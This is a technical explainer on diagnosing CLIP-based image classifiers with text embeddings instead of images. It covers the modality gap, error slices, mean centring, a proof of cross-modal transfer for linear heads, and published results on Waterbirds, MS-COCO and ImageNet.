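# Diagnosing image classifiers with text embeddings instead of images

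## Image classifiers, shared embedding spaces and tests written in words

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as waterbird and landbird. Its developers normally test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training set, and count the mistakes. Text-based diagnosis uses sentences instead of those pictures. This is possible for classifiers built on CLIP or a similar model, because the model turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length. Developers can then give the classifier the numbers for "a photo of a gull in a forest" instead of the numbers for a photograph, and use the output to predict how it would classify real photographs of gulls in forests.

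Forecasts are useful because pictures are in short supply. Test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and have the same gaps. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that detects cows on grass but misses cows on a beach. It would get a perfect score on a test set made up of pastures. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays by relying on chest drains, the tubes that doctors typically insert as treatment. These models often fail on X-rays without a drain, which matters because those patients may still need treatment.

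Most methods for finding such failures need pictures of them. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) argue that collecting pictures for every context that might matter is often infeasible, whereas anyone can write "on a beach" after "a photo of a cow". The main methods that use text instead are their DrML and the later LaVMD, by Jiang and colleagues.

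### One space for pictures and sentences

An embedding is the vector that an encoder, a neural network, produces for an image or a text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in the version that Zhang and colleagues use), so images and texts share one joint embedding space.

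Contrastive training makes the space useful. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, embeds all the images and texts, and computes a similarity score for every image with every text. Of the $N^2$ scores, $N$ belong to real pairs and $N^2 - N$ to mismatched ones. The loss measures how well the scores pick out each image's caption from the $N$ texts and each text's image from the $N$ images. Training adjusts the two encoders so that real pairs score higher than mismatched ones. The team used a batch size of 32,768, so each caption had to be distinguished from 32,767 others.

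The score is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the cosine is simply the dot product.

The loss falls when a photograph of a gull scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The photograph and its caption don't need to have the same embedding for this to happen, and in practice they don't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models like CLIP embed images and texts "at arm's length" from each other, in two separate regions of the joint space. This separation is called the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as a common and pronounced feature of two-encoder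 models. The gap is the central concern for text-based diagnosis because a classifier fitted to vectors from one region has to handle vectors from the other.

Two kinds of classifier can use this space. The more common kind in diagnosis work is a head, a small classifier trained on image embeddings while CLIP's own encoders stay frozen. The simplest head is a linear layer with one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes $w_c \cdot x + b_c$ for an image embedding $x$ and picks the class with the highest result. A multi-layer perceptron adds a hidden layer between the input and the output. Both heads take a list of 512 numbers as input, not pixels, so they can also take a text embedding, though the resulting prediction may not be meaningful.

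A zero-shot classifier needs no task images. The text encoder embeds a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird", and these text embeddings serve as the weight vectors. The classifier assigns an image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier (a logistic regression without the constants) whose weights come from a text encoder instead of from training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also treats prompts as linear probes of the image embedding.

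Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million training images. On most datasets, though, it fell 10 to 25 percentage points short of a fully supervised linear classifier. People with labelled pictures therefore have good reason to train a classifier head, but the head can learn accidental patterns in those pictures. Testing with a sentence also works differently for the two kinds of classifier. A zero-shot classifier normally compares images with text, but when given a sentence it compares text with text, so the test doesn't cross the gap between image and text embeddings.

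### Slices, attributes and the test datasets

An attribute is a property of an image that someone can put into words and that may affect the prediction: background, colour, a person's age. A slice is the set of inputs that share a combination of class and attributes, for instance all waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues define an error slice as a slice $S$ of the test set $X$ with

$$e(S) \gg e(X),$$

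where $e$ is the classifier's error rate. The sign $\gg$ leaves open how much worse is bad enough, and other authors also choose a different yardstick. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare accuracy inside the slice with accuracy outside it, and in their experiments with trained models they asked for a difference of ten percentage points. Jiang and colleagues compare the slice with all images of the same class. This is more than bookkeeping. Suppose a classifier is poor at waterbirds everywhere. Waterbirds in forests may then count as an error slice against the whole test set, but not against other waterbirds, because the forest has nothing to do with it.

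A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs, sorted the species into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds, and pasted the birds onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier can therefore do well in training by recognizing the background instead of the bird.

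A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average in testing but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The average stayed high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. A group with the share of those 56 images can be wrong 40% of the time and lower the average by less than half a percentage point. The team could measure the weak group properly only because they had made the pictures themselves and had split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set.

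Four other datasets recur in this work:

- FairFace consists of face photographs with labels for race, age and gender; the task is to classify gender. Zhang and colleagues resampled the training set to the demographics of the state of Montana, which made it 92.8% White and 0.3% Black. Out of some 17,000 images that leaves about fifty Black faces, so the dataset tests for under-representation.
- dSpritesV, which the same team generated, contains triangles and squares in six colours. The training set has only orange triangles and green squares. Colour alone is enough to classify every training image, and a green triangle or a pink one is something entirely new.
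- CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The usual task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender: the training set of 162,770 images includes 1,387 blond men.
- NICO++ has broad classes such as mammals, birds and plants in contexts such as rock, grass and water. Jiang and colleagues sampled it so that 95% of the images in a class show the context they had paired with that class.

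### The procedure

A diagnosis by text has five steps, here with Waterbirds as the example.

1. Train the classifier, or obtain one. In DrML it is a head on frozen CLIP image embeddings. LaVMD extends the method to a classifier with its own image network by training an adapter, a map from CLIP's space into the features of that network, on unlabelled images.
2. Correct the embeddings for the modality gap. Both methods use mean centring: subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding, and the average text embedding from every text embedding. With a head this has to come before training, so that the head fits the centred vectors.
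3. Write the probe texts, the sentences that will serve as test inputs. Zhang and colleagues combined 200 bird species with four places in the template "a photo of a {species} in the {place}" and got 800 sentences. Nobody has to label them. Whoever writes "gull" already knows that the right answer is waterbird.
4. Score the slices. Embed each sentence, run the classifier on it, and record whether it gave the right class or how much probability it put on that class. Average over the sentences in a slice and sort the slices from worst to best.
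5. Check the worst slices with images.

For example, the text encoder turns "a photo of a gull in the bamboo forest" into a vector of 512 numbers, and the average text embedding is subtracted from it. The head then computes a score for waterbird and a score for landbird. If the head learned to rely on backgrounds during training, the part of the vector that encodes the forest should push the prediction towards landbird, much as the forest in a photograph would. This assumes that the head gives similar predictions on matching images and texts, a property called cross-modal transfer, which a joint embedding space does not guarantee.

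The fifth step still requires images, but only of a few named slices, instead of a collection broad enough to contain every failure by chance. The published tests made this step easier because Waterbirds, FairFace and dSpritesV already have images for the slices in question. The researchers had also arranged the failures beforehand, which is a sensible way to score a method but a weaker test than finding a failure that nobody had planted.

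### Finding slices from images

Before DrML, error analysis already used language to name failures that had been found with images, in an approach called slice discovery. Given a trained classifier and a labelled set of images, slice discovery looks for groups of images that the classifier gets wrong and that have something recognisable in common.

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, works in three stages. It embeds the labelled images with CLIP or a similar model. It then fits a mixture model, a form of clustering, to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions all at once, so that images fall into the same cluster when they resemble each other and also go wrong in the same way. Finally it looks for words. It averages the image embeddings in a cluster to get $\bar z_{\text{slice}}$, subtracts the average embedding $\bar z_{\text{class}}$ of the commonest class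 there, and ranks a large stock of phrases by

$$z_{\text{text}} \cdot (\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

The subtraction removes what merely says "bird" and leaves what sets these birds apart.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a direction instead of clusters. For each class, they train a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on CLIP embeddings of validation images to separate those the original model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. To describe it in words, they subtract the embedding of a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a fuller one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", and measure how closely the difference aligns with the direction. In one test, the model had to distinguish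 old faces from young ones, and the hard groups were old women and young men. These groups made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors.

Both methods rank captions by differences, which largely cancels a constant offset between image and text embeddings. The modality gap therefore affects them less than it affects DrML, which passes each text embedding through the classifier on its own.

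The task is hard even with images to work from. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. On slices that came from a correlation, as in Waterbirds, a crude baseline that only sorts images by true and predicted class did better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can give its users a false sense of security.

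The deeper limit is that clustering cannot find a group with no images in the dataset. Later methods often tag images with attributes and group them by tag, but they too "remain bounded by passive evaluation datasets" (*FailureAtlas*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues ran Domino on their own three datasets. With test images distributed like the training images, it missed most of the main error slices, and on FairFace it returned slices of the majority group. When they added images of the missing combinations in dSpritesV, Domino found the green triangles and orange squares, but its descriptions left out the colour. They also criticise Domino for missing pink triangles. This seems unfair, since the classifier was 98.6% accurate on pink triangles in their own image check, which suggests there was no error slice to find.

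Domino works from images and needs only a classifier's predictions on them, so it can be used with any classifier, and it groups errors that really occurred. DrML needs no labelled images of the failure, but it applies only to heads on a CLIP-like encoder and can find only failures its user thought to write down. Some recent work tries to combine the two approaches. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for object detection and segmentation, uses a language model's background knowledge and visual evidence to propose where a vision model might fail, then tests each proposal statistically against the model's errors on actual images.

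## When a classifier trained on images gives the same answer to text

Text-based diagnosis depends on cross-modal transfer, which Zhang and colleagues define formally. Draw an image and its caption at random from a set of pairs, let $x$ and $y$ be their embeddings, and let $h$ be the classifier. Transfer holds when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[D(h(x), h(y))] \approx 0,$$

where $D$ measures how far two predictions differ. The simplest $D$ is 1 when the predicted classes differ and 0 when they match. The expression is then the share of pairs on which the head gives two different answers.

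The definition requires a head to give the same answer to an image and its matching sentence, even if that answer is wrong. If the head classifies a photo of a gull in a forest as a landbird, it should make the same mistake on the sentence, because the tester is looking for such mistakes. But a head that gives one answer to every input also meets the definition perfectly, so a high rate of agreement means little until the head is also known to be accurate.

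### A proof for linear heads

Zhang and colleagues prove that one kind of head transfers exactly. Their Proposition A.1 has four premises:

- **Constant gap.** There is a single vector $g$ such that $x - y = g$ for every image and its caption.
- **Orthogonality.** The vector $g$ stands at right angles to the variation among image embeddings, so $g \cdot x = g \cdot x'$ for any two images.
- **Zero mean.** After the part along $g$ is removed, the image embeddings average to zero.
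- **Quadratic loss with a penalty.** The head is a linear map $h(x) = Wx$, with one row of $W$ per class and no added constants, and $W$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde e_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The target $\tilde e_c$ is a vector with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, minus the average of these vectors over the images. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which penalizes large weights. The conclusion is that $Wx = Wy$ for every pair, so the head gives an image and its caption the same score for every class, which is a stronger result than picking the same class.

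The proof splits each image embedding into two parts. By orthogonality every image contains the same amount of $g$, so $x = p + a g$, where $p$ is perpendicular to $g$ and $a$ is the same number for all images. The head's output is therefore $Wp + aWg$. An average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the spread around it. Since both $p$ and the targets average to zero, the average error is just $aWg$, and the loss becomes

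$$a^2 \lVert Wg \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wp - \tilde e_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2.$$

The middle term doesn't depend on $Wg$, because $p$ has no component along $g$. The first term and the part of the penalty that involves $g$ are both smallest when $Wg = 0$. No term is reduced by making $Wg$ nonzero, so the best $W$ has $Wg = 0$. Therefore $Wx - Wy = W(x - y) = Wg = 0$.

Only that last line relies on the gap being constant. If a caption differs from its image by $g$ plus another term, the head may still respond to that term. Orthogonality makes the direction $g$ useless for telling classes apart. Without it, photographs of waterbirds could lie further along $g$ than photographs of landbirds, and a good fit would then put weight on that direction.

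The zero mean and the balanced targets keep the head from using $g$ as a bias. Every image contains the same amount of $g$, so a weight on $g$ adds the same number to a class's score for every image, just as the constant $b_c$ does in an ordinary linear layer. A head without constants would need such a number if one class were more common than another or if the embeddings were off-centre, and subtracting the averages removes that need. The penalty matters when $a = 0$, meaning that images have no component along $g$. The quadratic loss then does not depend on $Wg$, and only the penalty sets it to zero.

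These premises have some basis in how contrastive training works. In *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024) derive how the contrastive loss moves embeddings during training. It moves each image embedding by a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings, and each text embedding by a weighted sum of differences between image embeddings. If the text embeddings don't differ from each other along some direction, the loss doesn't move the image embeddings along it, so a separation between image and text embeddings in that direction persists.

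They trace such directions to the untrained network. In a randomly initialised CLIP model, 25 dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation among image embeddings, and 230 did so for text embeddings. That leaves at least 257 of the 512 dimensions in which both kinds of embedding are nearly constant, usually at different values. In a simulation with 1,000 synthetic pairs, 200,000 training steps aligned the dimensions that varied but reduced the distance across the constant ones only from 0.99 to 0.82. Real embeddings fit the premises approximately, and class averages fit them better than individual pairs do.

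### An example in three dimensions

Take two images and their captions, all of length one:

| | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
| Landbird | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) |

The first coordinate separates the birds, the third separates images from texts, and the second is unused. The gap is $g = (0, 0, 1.6)$ for both pairs, and all the geometric premises hold. The waterbird image has a cosine of −0.28 with its own caption and −1 with the other, so it is more similar to the correct caption, as contrastive training requires. But its cosine with the landbird image is 0.28, higher than with either caption.

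A positive score means waterbird and a negative one means landbird. A head with weights (1, 0, 0) and no constant gives the two images scores of 0.6 and −0.6, and gives the two captions the same scores. It transfers, as the proposition implies, because it has no weight along $g$.

A second head has weights (1, 0, 0.5) and a constant of −0.4. It scores the waterbird image $0.6 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.6$ and the landbird image $-0.6 + 0.4 - 0.4 = -0.6$, so no test on images of this kind could distinguish it from the first head. But it scores the waterbird caption $0.6 - 0.4 - 0.4 = -0.2$ and the landbird caption $-0.6 - 0.4 - 0.4 = -1.4$, assigning both to landbird. A tester using these captions would conclude that the head can't recognise waterbirds.

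Each caption scores $w \cdot g = 0.8$ lower than its image, whatever the image shows. The captions therefore rank in the same order as their images, and a comparison between gulls in forests and gulls at sea would still be correct. However, the shift would make a count of errors wrong. It would also distort a comparison between waterbird and landbird sentences, because it makes every waterbird sentence look harder and every landbird sentence look easier.

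### Mean centring

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues train the head on $x - \mathbb{E}[x]$ and test it on $y - \mathbb{E}[y]$. In the example, the average image is (0, 0, 0.8) and the average caption is (0, 0, −0.8). After subtraction, the waterbird image and its caption both become (0.6, 0, 0), and the landbird pair becomes (−0.6, 0, 0). The third coordinate is now always 0, so the head's weight on it has no effect. With its weights still at (1, 0, 0.5) and its constant refitted to 0, the faulty head gives the captions the same scores as the images.

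The same algebra also works for a head trained on uncentred images. Subtracting the average text embedding from the probe text's embedding and adding the average image embedding gives an input that the head can use without modification.

Centring removes everything the texts have in common, which may include more than the gap. If every probe text were about waterbirds, subtracting their average would also remove "waterbird". In the example, centring the waterbird caption on its own leaves a vector of zeros. The average should therefore come from texts with roughly the same mix of content as the images.

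*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that shifting CLIP's embeddings to close the gap distorted their geometry and markedly lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. A shift changes the angles between vectors, which harms a classifier that relies on cosine similarity. A linear head trained after the shift avoids this problem because its constant term can offset any shift. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' linear head scored practically the same on images with and without centring.

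### Heads trained in the usual way

The proposition covers a quadratic loss with a weight penalty, but the heads in DrML apparently had neither. Zhang and colleagues trained them for 25 passes through the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and mention no penalty. The loss was evidently cross-entropy, because one of their tables lists a loss of 0.694 for an untrained head, which is about $\ln 2$. Binary cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) takes that value when a head gives equal probability to both answers in every case.

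With cross-entropy and a separate constant $b$, the images no longer force $w \cdot g$ to zero. They all contain the same amount $a$ of $g$, so $w \cdot g$ and $b$ affect their scores only through the sum $a(w \cdot g) + b$. Any division of that sum between the two terms fits the images equally well. Text embeddings contain a different amount of $g$, so their scores depend on how the sum is divided.

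Suppose training in the example starts from a weight of 0.5 on the third coordinate and a constant of 0. The two images are symmetrical, so the best fit needs $0.8 w_3 + b = 0$. Plain gradient descent changes $w_3$ and $b$ in the ratio 0.8 to 1, because the third coordinate of every image is 0.8. Training ends near $w_3 = 0.30$ and $b = -0.24$. Most of the initial weight along $g$ remains, which lowers the captions' scores by 0.49. With centred images, this weight would not change during training, but it would also do no harm.

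Longer training helps in one respect, by reducing the leftover's relative effect on the score. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied logistic regression without a penalty on classes that a linear boundary can separate completely. The weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. In the three-dimensional example, the useful first weight $w_1$ keeps growing while the leftover stays the same. The waterbird caption scores $0.6 w_1 - 0.49$, so once $w_1$ passes about 0.8 the score is positive and both captions get the right class.

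This is weaker than the proposition in three ways. First, training approaches the limiting direction very slowly, logarithmically in the convergence of the loss as Soudry and colleagues show, so 25 passes with Adam may end far from it. Second, the theorem doesn't apply to the many real tasks that are not separable. Third, the limit need not have $w \cdot g = 0$. Soudry and colleagues state their result for classifiers without a constant, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that one can treat the constant as one more input feature. The maximum-margin solution then keeps the total weight small by splitting any constant the classes need between $b$ and the weight along $g$. In the example, 39% of the constant would end up on the third coordinate, where its sign flips for text.

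An ordinary head therefore only tends to give the same answer to text as to images. Weight along $g$ doesn't help to separate the classes, and a well-trained head will often have enough weight in other directions to outweigh it. Centring is safer to rely on because it removes the constant gap however the head got its weights. Neither argument supports a firm conclusion about multi-layer perceptrons, and a classifier with its own image network needs an adapter, which can introduce further errors.

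### Tests on captions

The fullest test of transfer uses MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each photograph has five captions written by people and labels showing which of 80 kinds of object it contains. Zhang and colleagues picked one caption per photograph at random, which gave them 118,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for testing. They trained some heads on image embeddings and tested them on caption embeddings, and did the reverse with others.

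Their main measure is macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines precision (the share of the head's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over the 80 labels, so rare objects count as much as common ones. Consistency is the share of single-label decisions that are the same for an image and its caption.

| Head | Trained on | Centred | Macro F1, same modality | Macro F1, other modality | Consistency |
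|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Images | No | 0.679 | 0.543 | 96.4% |
| Linear | Images | Yes | 0.678 | 0.617 | 98.4% |
| Perceptron | Images | No | 0.716 | 0.614 | 97.9% |
| Perceptron | Images | Yes | 0.713 | 0.636 | 98.1% |
| Linear | Captions | No | 0.663 | 0.483 | 95.3% |
| Linear | Captions | Yes | 0.663 | 0.477 | 98.6% |
| Perceptron | Captions | No | 0.683 | 0.593 | 98.0% |
| Perceptron | Captions | Yes | 0.676 | 0.617 | 98.0% |

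An image-trained linear head has a macro F1 of 0.679 on images and 0.543 on captions. Centring raises the caption score to 0.617, recovering a little over half of the loss. Some loss was to be expected, because a caption seldom mentions every object in the picture. A linear head trained and tested on captions reaches only 0.663, so that is a fairer target for the transferred head than 0.679, and 0.617 is quite close to it.

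The perceptron gains only 0.022 from centring, but it already transferred better without it. One likely reason for the linear head's larger gain is that most objects are absent from most pictures, so the head needs a strongly negative constant for almost every label. Without centring, it can put part of that constant on the direction $g$, where it has the opposite effect on captions. Nobody seems to have checked this directly, but it would explain why centring reduces the linear head's loss on captions from 0.119 to 0.072, while the perceptron's hardly changes.

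The consistency figures are much less impressive than they look, because a head with random weights already scores 86.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this score. The many absent labels are an unlikely explanation, because the random head's loss of $\ln 2$ and micro F1 (which pools all decisions) of 0.066 are what one would expect from a head that marks about half of the 80 labels as present when only about three are. Perhaps the random head gives much the same answers whatever the input, which would produce agreement without any recognition.

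For a trained head, the absent labels inflate consistency. At 96.4% consistency, 3.6% of the 80 decisions per picture are still inconsistent. That is about three decisions, roughly the number of labelled objects in a picture. Centring cuts the number of inconsistent decisions to a little over one. It also raises the caption-trained linear head's consistency on images by more than three points while slightly lowering its macro F1, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

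### Tests on class names

On ImageNet, the transferred head was more accurate on text than on images. Zhang and colleagues split the 50,000 validation photographs into 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has no captions, so they put the thousand class names into 80 templates, such as "a blurry photo of a {class}" or "a sculpture of a {class}", which gave 80,000 texts. A linear head trained on the photographs classified 70.9% of the test photographs correctly and 85.2% of the texts, or 87.5% of the texts with centring. The perceptron classified 66.9% of the photographs and 77.6% of the texts correctly.

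The texts are easier to classify than photographs because each one names its class. A photograph may show the object half hidden, at an odd angle or beside an object from another of the thousand classes, and two similar breeds of dog may be hard to tell apart by sight even though their names are entirely different. A template like "a blurry photo of a {class}" adds the word "blurry" but leaves the class name legible. A linear head trained on the texts classified 99.7% of held-out texts correctly, which shows how easy they are to tell apart. By that standard, 85.2% accuracy is low for sentences that contain the answer.

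Transfer in the other direction was poor. The text-trained linear head scored 49.5% on photographs, and 50.5% with centring. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which lack the diversity a head needs to learn good boundaries. The gap between 85% in one direction and 50% in the other makes ImageNet a weak test of whether text and images are interchangeable. The gap does show that accuracy on sentences can't be used to predict accuracy on photographs, so a diagnosis has to use differences between slices. Whether those differences carry over to images has to be tested separately, because neither MS-COCO labels nor ImageNet classes measure the effect of a background or a colour.

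### Zero-shot classifiers

For a zero-shot classifier, *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) gives the predicted probability of class $k$ for an image embedding $v$ as

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(v \cdot t_j / T)},$$

where $t_k$ is the average text embedding of several prompts for the class and $T$ is a number learned during CLIP's training. In a diagnosis, the embedding $u$ of a probe text replaces $v$.

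A constant gap doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, even without centring. If $u = v - g$, then $u \cdot t_k = v \cdot t_k - g \cdot t_k$, and $g \cdot t_k$ is the same for every class as long as $g$ is orthogonal to the variation among texts. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so subtracting the same amount from each score has no effect. With the two captions of the three-dimensional example as class weights, the waterbird image scores −0.28 and −1 for the two classes and its caption scores 1 and 0.28, so the first class leads by 0.72 in both cases.

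When the input is text, the calculation doesn't use the image encoder. Suppose the class prompt is "a photo of a waterbird" and the probe text is the same sentence. The cosine is 1, the maximum, so the classifier gets the answer right however badly it handles photographs. "A photo of a gull in the forest" is a less trivial probe, but it still only tests whether the text encoder places gulls nearer to waterbirds than to landbirds. It can't show whether the image encoder fails to detect birds among leaves.

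Zhang and colleagues give a second argument for transfer, which assumes nothing about the shape of the gap. They set a head's weights for each class to the sum of that class's image embeddings, which is roughly what one step of gradient descent from zero would produce. A text's score for a class is then its total similarity to the class's images, and contrastive training controls the similarity between images and texts. Assuming a slightly different loss from CLIP's, they show that a text scores highest for its own class if training is perfect, the embeddings have unlimited length and texts pair only with images of their own class. This establishes that a transferable head exists, but not that ordinary training produces one.

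The two kinds of classifier are the ends of a continuous scale. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) models a class name as a noisy observation of the average image embedding of its class, worth as much as $\kappa$ labelled images. In a classifier that combines the name with $n$ images per class, the name's share of the decision is $\kappa/(n + \kappa)$. For CLIP, $\kappa$ is about 4, since the zero-shot classifier performs about as well as a head trained on four images per class. A probe text is compared only with other texts when the classifier uses no images, but the name's share falls to 20% with 16 images per class.

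Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's text-to-text similarities can be trusted at all. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that the contrastive loss compares images only with texts, so it doesn't control the distance between two texts. In one experiment, they turned each test image into a pseudo-text by searching for an artificial word that brought the embedding of "a photo of" that word as close as possible to the image's embedding. When they used these pseudo-texts in place of the images for zero-shot classification, so that text was compared with text, the smaller CLIP model's average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 61.9% to 56.4%. Reducing a photograph to one word may itself lose information, but the same pseudo-texts improved image retrieval, which Mistretta and colleagues take as evidence that lost information doesn't explain the drop.

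Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this freedom does not exist. An image has a fixed similarity to each text, and its similarities to 512 suitable texts give a system of linear equations that can be solved for its exact position. The similarities between images and texts therefore determine those between images. The same algebra would work for texts, using their similarities to images. But the algebra requires similarities that are fixed exactly, and contrastive training mainly determines which similarities are higher than others.

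Herzog and Wang also suggest that retrieval improved because one artificial word keeps the main object and discards the rest. They got larger gains by projecting image embeddings onto the directions in which class names vary most. On driving scenes, however, the projection made retrieval by weather and time of day slightly worse. Probes that stay close to class names may therefore be poorly suited to diagnosis, which usually concerns the background. All of Herzog and Wang's experiments used images, so it remains unclear how reliable text-to-text comparison is.

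In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried such comparisons with 35 CLIP-like models and 23 datasets. They had GPT-3.5 write 50 long and deliberately confusing captions per class, ran each zero-shot classifier on the captions instead of images, and used the scores to predict which models would do best on the real images. The scores identified 25% of the true top five models, compared with an expected 14% from picking at random and 50% from ranking models by ImageNet accuracy. The study ranked whole models rather than slices within one model, but its results give little reason to trust a zero-shot classifier's answers to text as a stand-in for its answers to photographs.

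## What the modality gap leaves uncorrected

For an image $x$, its caption $y$, their gap $g = x - y$ and the average gap $\bar g$, the difference that remains after mean centring is

$$(x - \mathbb{E}[x]) - (y - \mathbb{E}[y]) = g - \bar g.$$

Centring removes the average gap between image and caption embeddings but leaves a remainder specific to each pair. This remainder would be zero if every pair had the same gap, as the proof for linear heads assumes. In CLIP it is about as long as the average gap, so a centred caption is still far from its image.

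### How much of the gap is shared

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on MS-COCO between individual photographs and their captions. These gaps have an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean gap. They also measured the gap between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding of each object class. These class-level gaps have an average length of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.94 with their mean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a constant vector approximates the gap well, particularly for classes.

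Their figures are enough to divide the gap into a shared part and a remainder, though they didn't do so themselves. A vector of length $\ell$ with a cosine of $c$ to the mean gap extends $\ell c$ along it and $\ell\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ at right angles to it. For a single pair, that gives $1.18 \times 0.70 \approx 0.83$ and $1.18 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.70^2} \approx 0.84$. The last two columns below repeat this arithmetic for the other published figures. The results are approximate because they are products of averages.

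| Model and data | Gap length | Cosine with mean gap | Shared part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MS-COCO, single pairs | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO, class averages | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, class averages | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ConVIRT (medical images and text), single pairs | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| VideoCLIP (videos and text), single pairs | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
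| CLASP (protein sequences and text), single pairs | 1.33 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.82 |

In CLIP, the shared part has length 0.83 for both pairs and classes, as expected of an average. Subtracting it removes about half of the squared distance between a caption and its image, leaving a remainder of length 0.84. Embeddings have length one and centring shortens them on average, so this remainder is at least 84% as long as a typical centred image embedding.

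However, the remainder affects a head only in the directions the head uses, and a linear head for two classes uses just one. If a remainder of length 0.84 were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, its component in each would be 0.037. This may be why heads transferred fairly well to MS-COCO captions despite the large remainder. But the spread isn't guaranteed to be even, and the tester can't tell how much of any one sentence's remainder lies in the head's direction.

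That makes a single sentence a weak stand-in for a photograph. An average over many sentences is better, because a linear head's average score over the sentences equals its score on their average embedding, and the parts of the remainder that vary from sentence to sentence cancel out. On MS-COCO, the remainder for class averages is 0.30, a little over a third of the figure for single pairs.

Averaging over more sentences doesn't reduce the remainder to zero. If the remainders within a class were independent of each other, averaging eight pairs would reduce 0.84 to 0.30, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.08. The 5,000 MS-COCO test photographs have about three labelled objects each, which gives nearly 190 photographs per label on average. So most of the observed 0.30 is probably a displacement shared across the class, which more captions of the same kind would reproduce. The ImageNet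 figure of 0.56 is more worrying for diagnosis because the ImageNet texts came from templates, as probe texts usually do, whereas people wrote the MS-COCO captions to describe particular photographs.

In the DrML experiments, Zhang and colleagues correlated the head's performance on the sentences for a slice with its performance on the slice's images. When they replaced one well-worded sentence per slice with several phrasings, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.68 on Waterbirds, from 0.70 to 0.72 on FairFace and from 0.76 to 0.79 on dSpritesV. Such small gains would be expected if different phrasings of the same content share most of their remainder.

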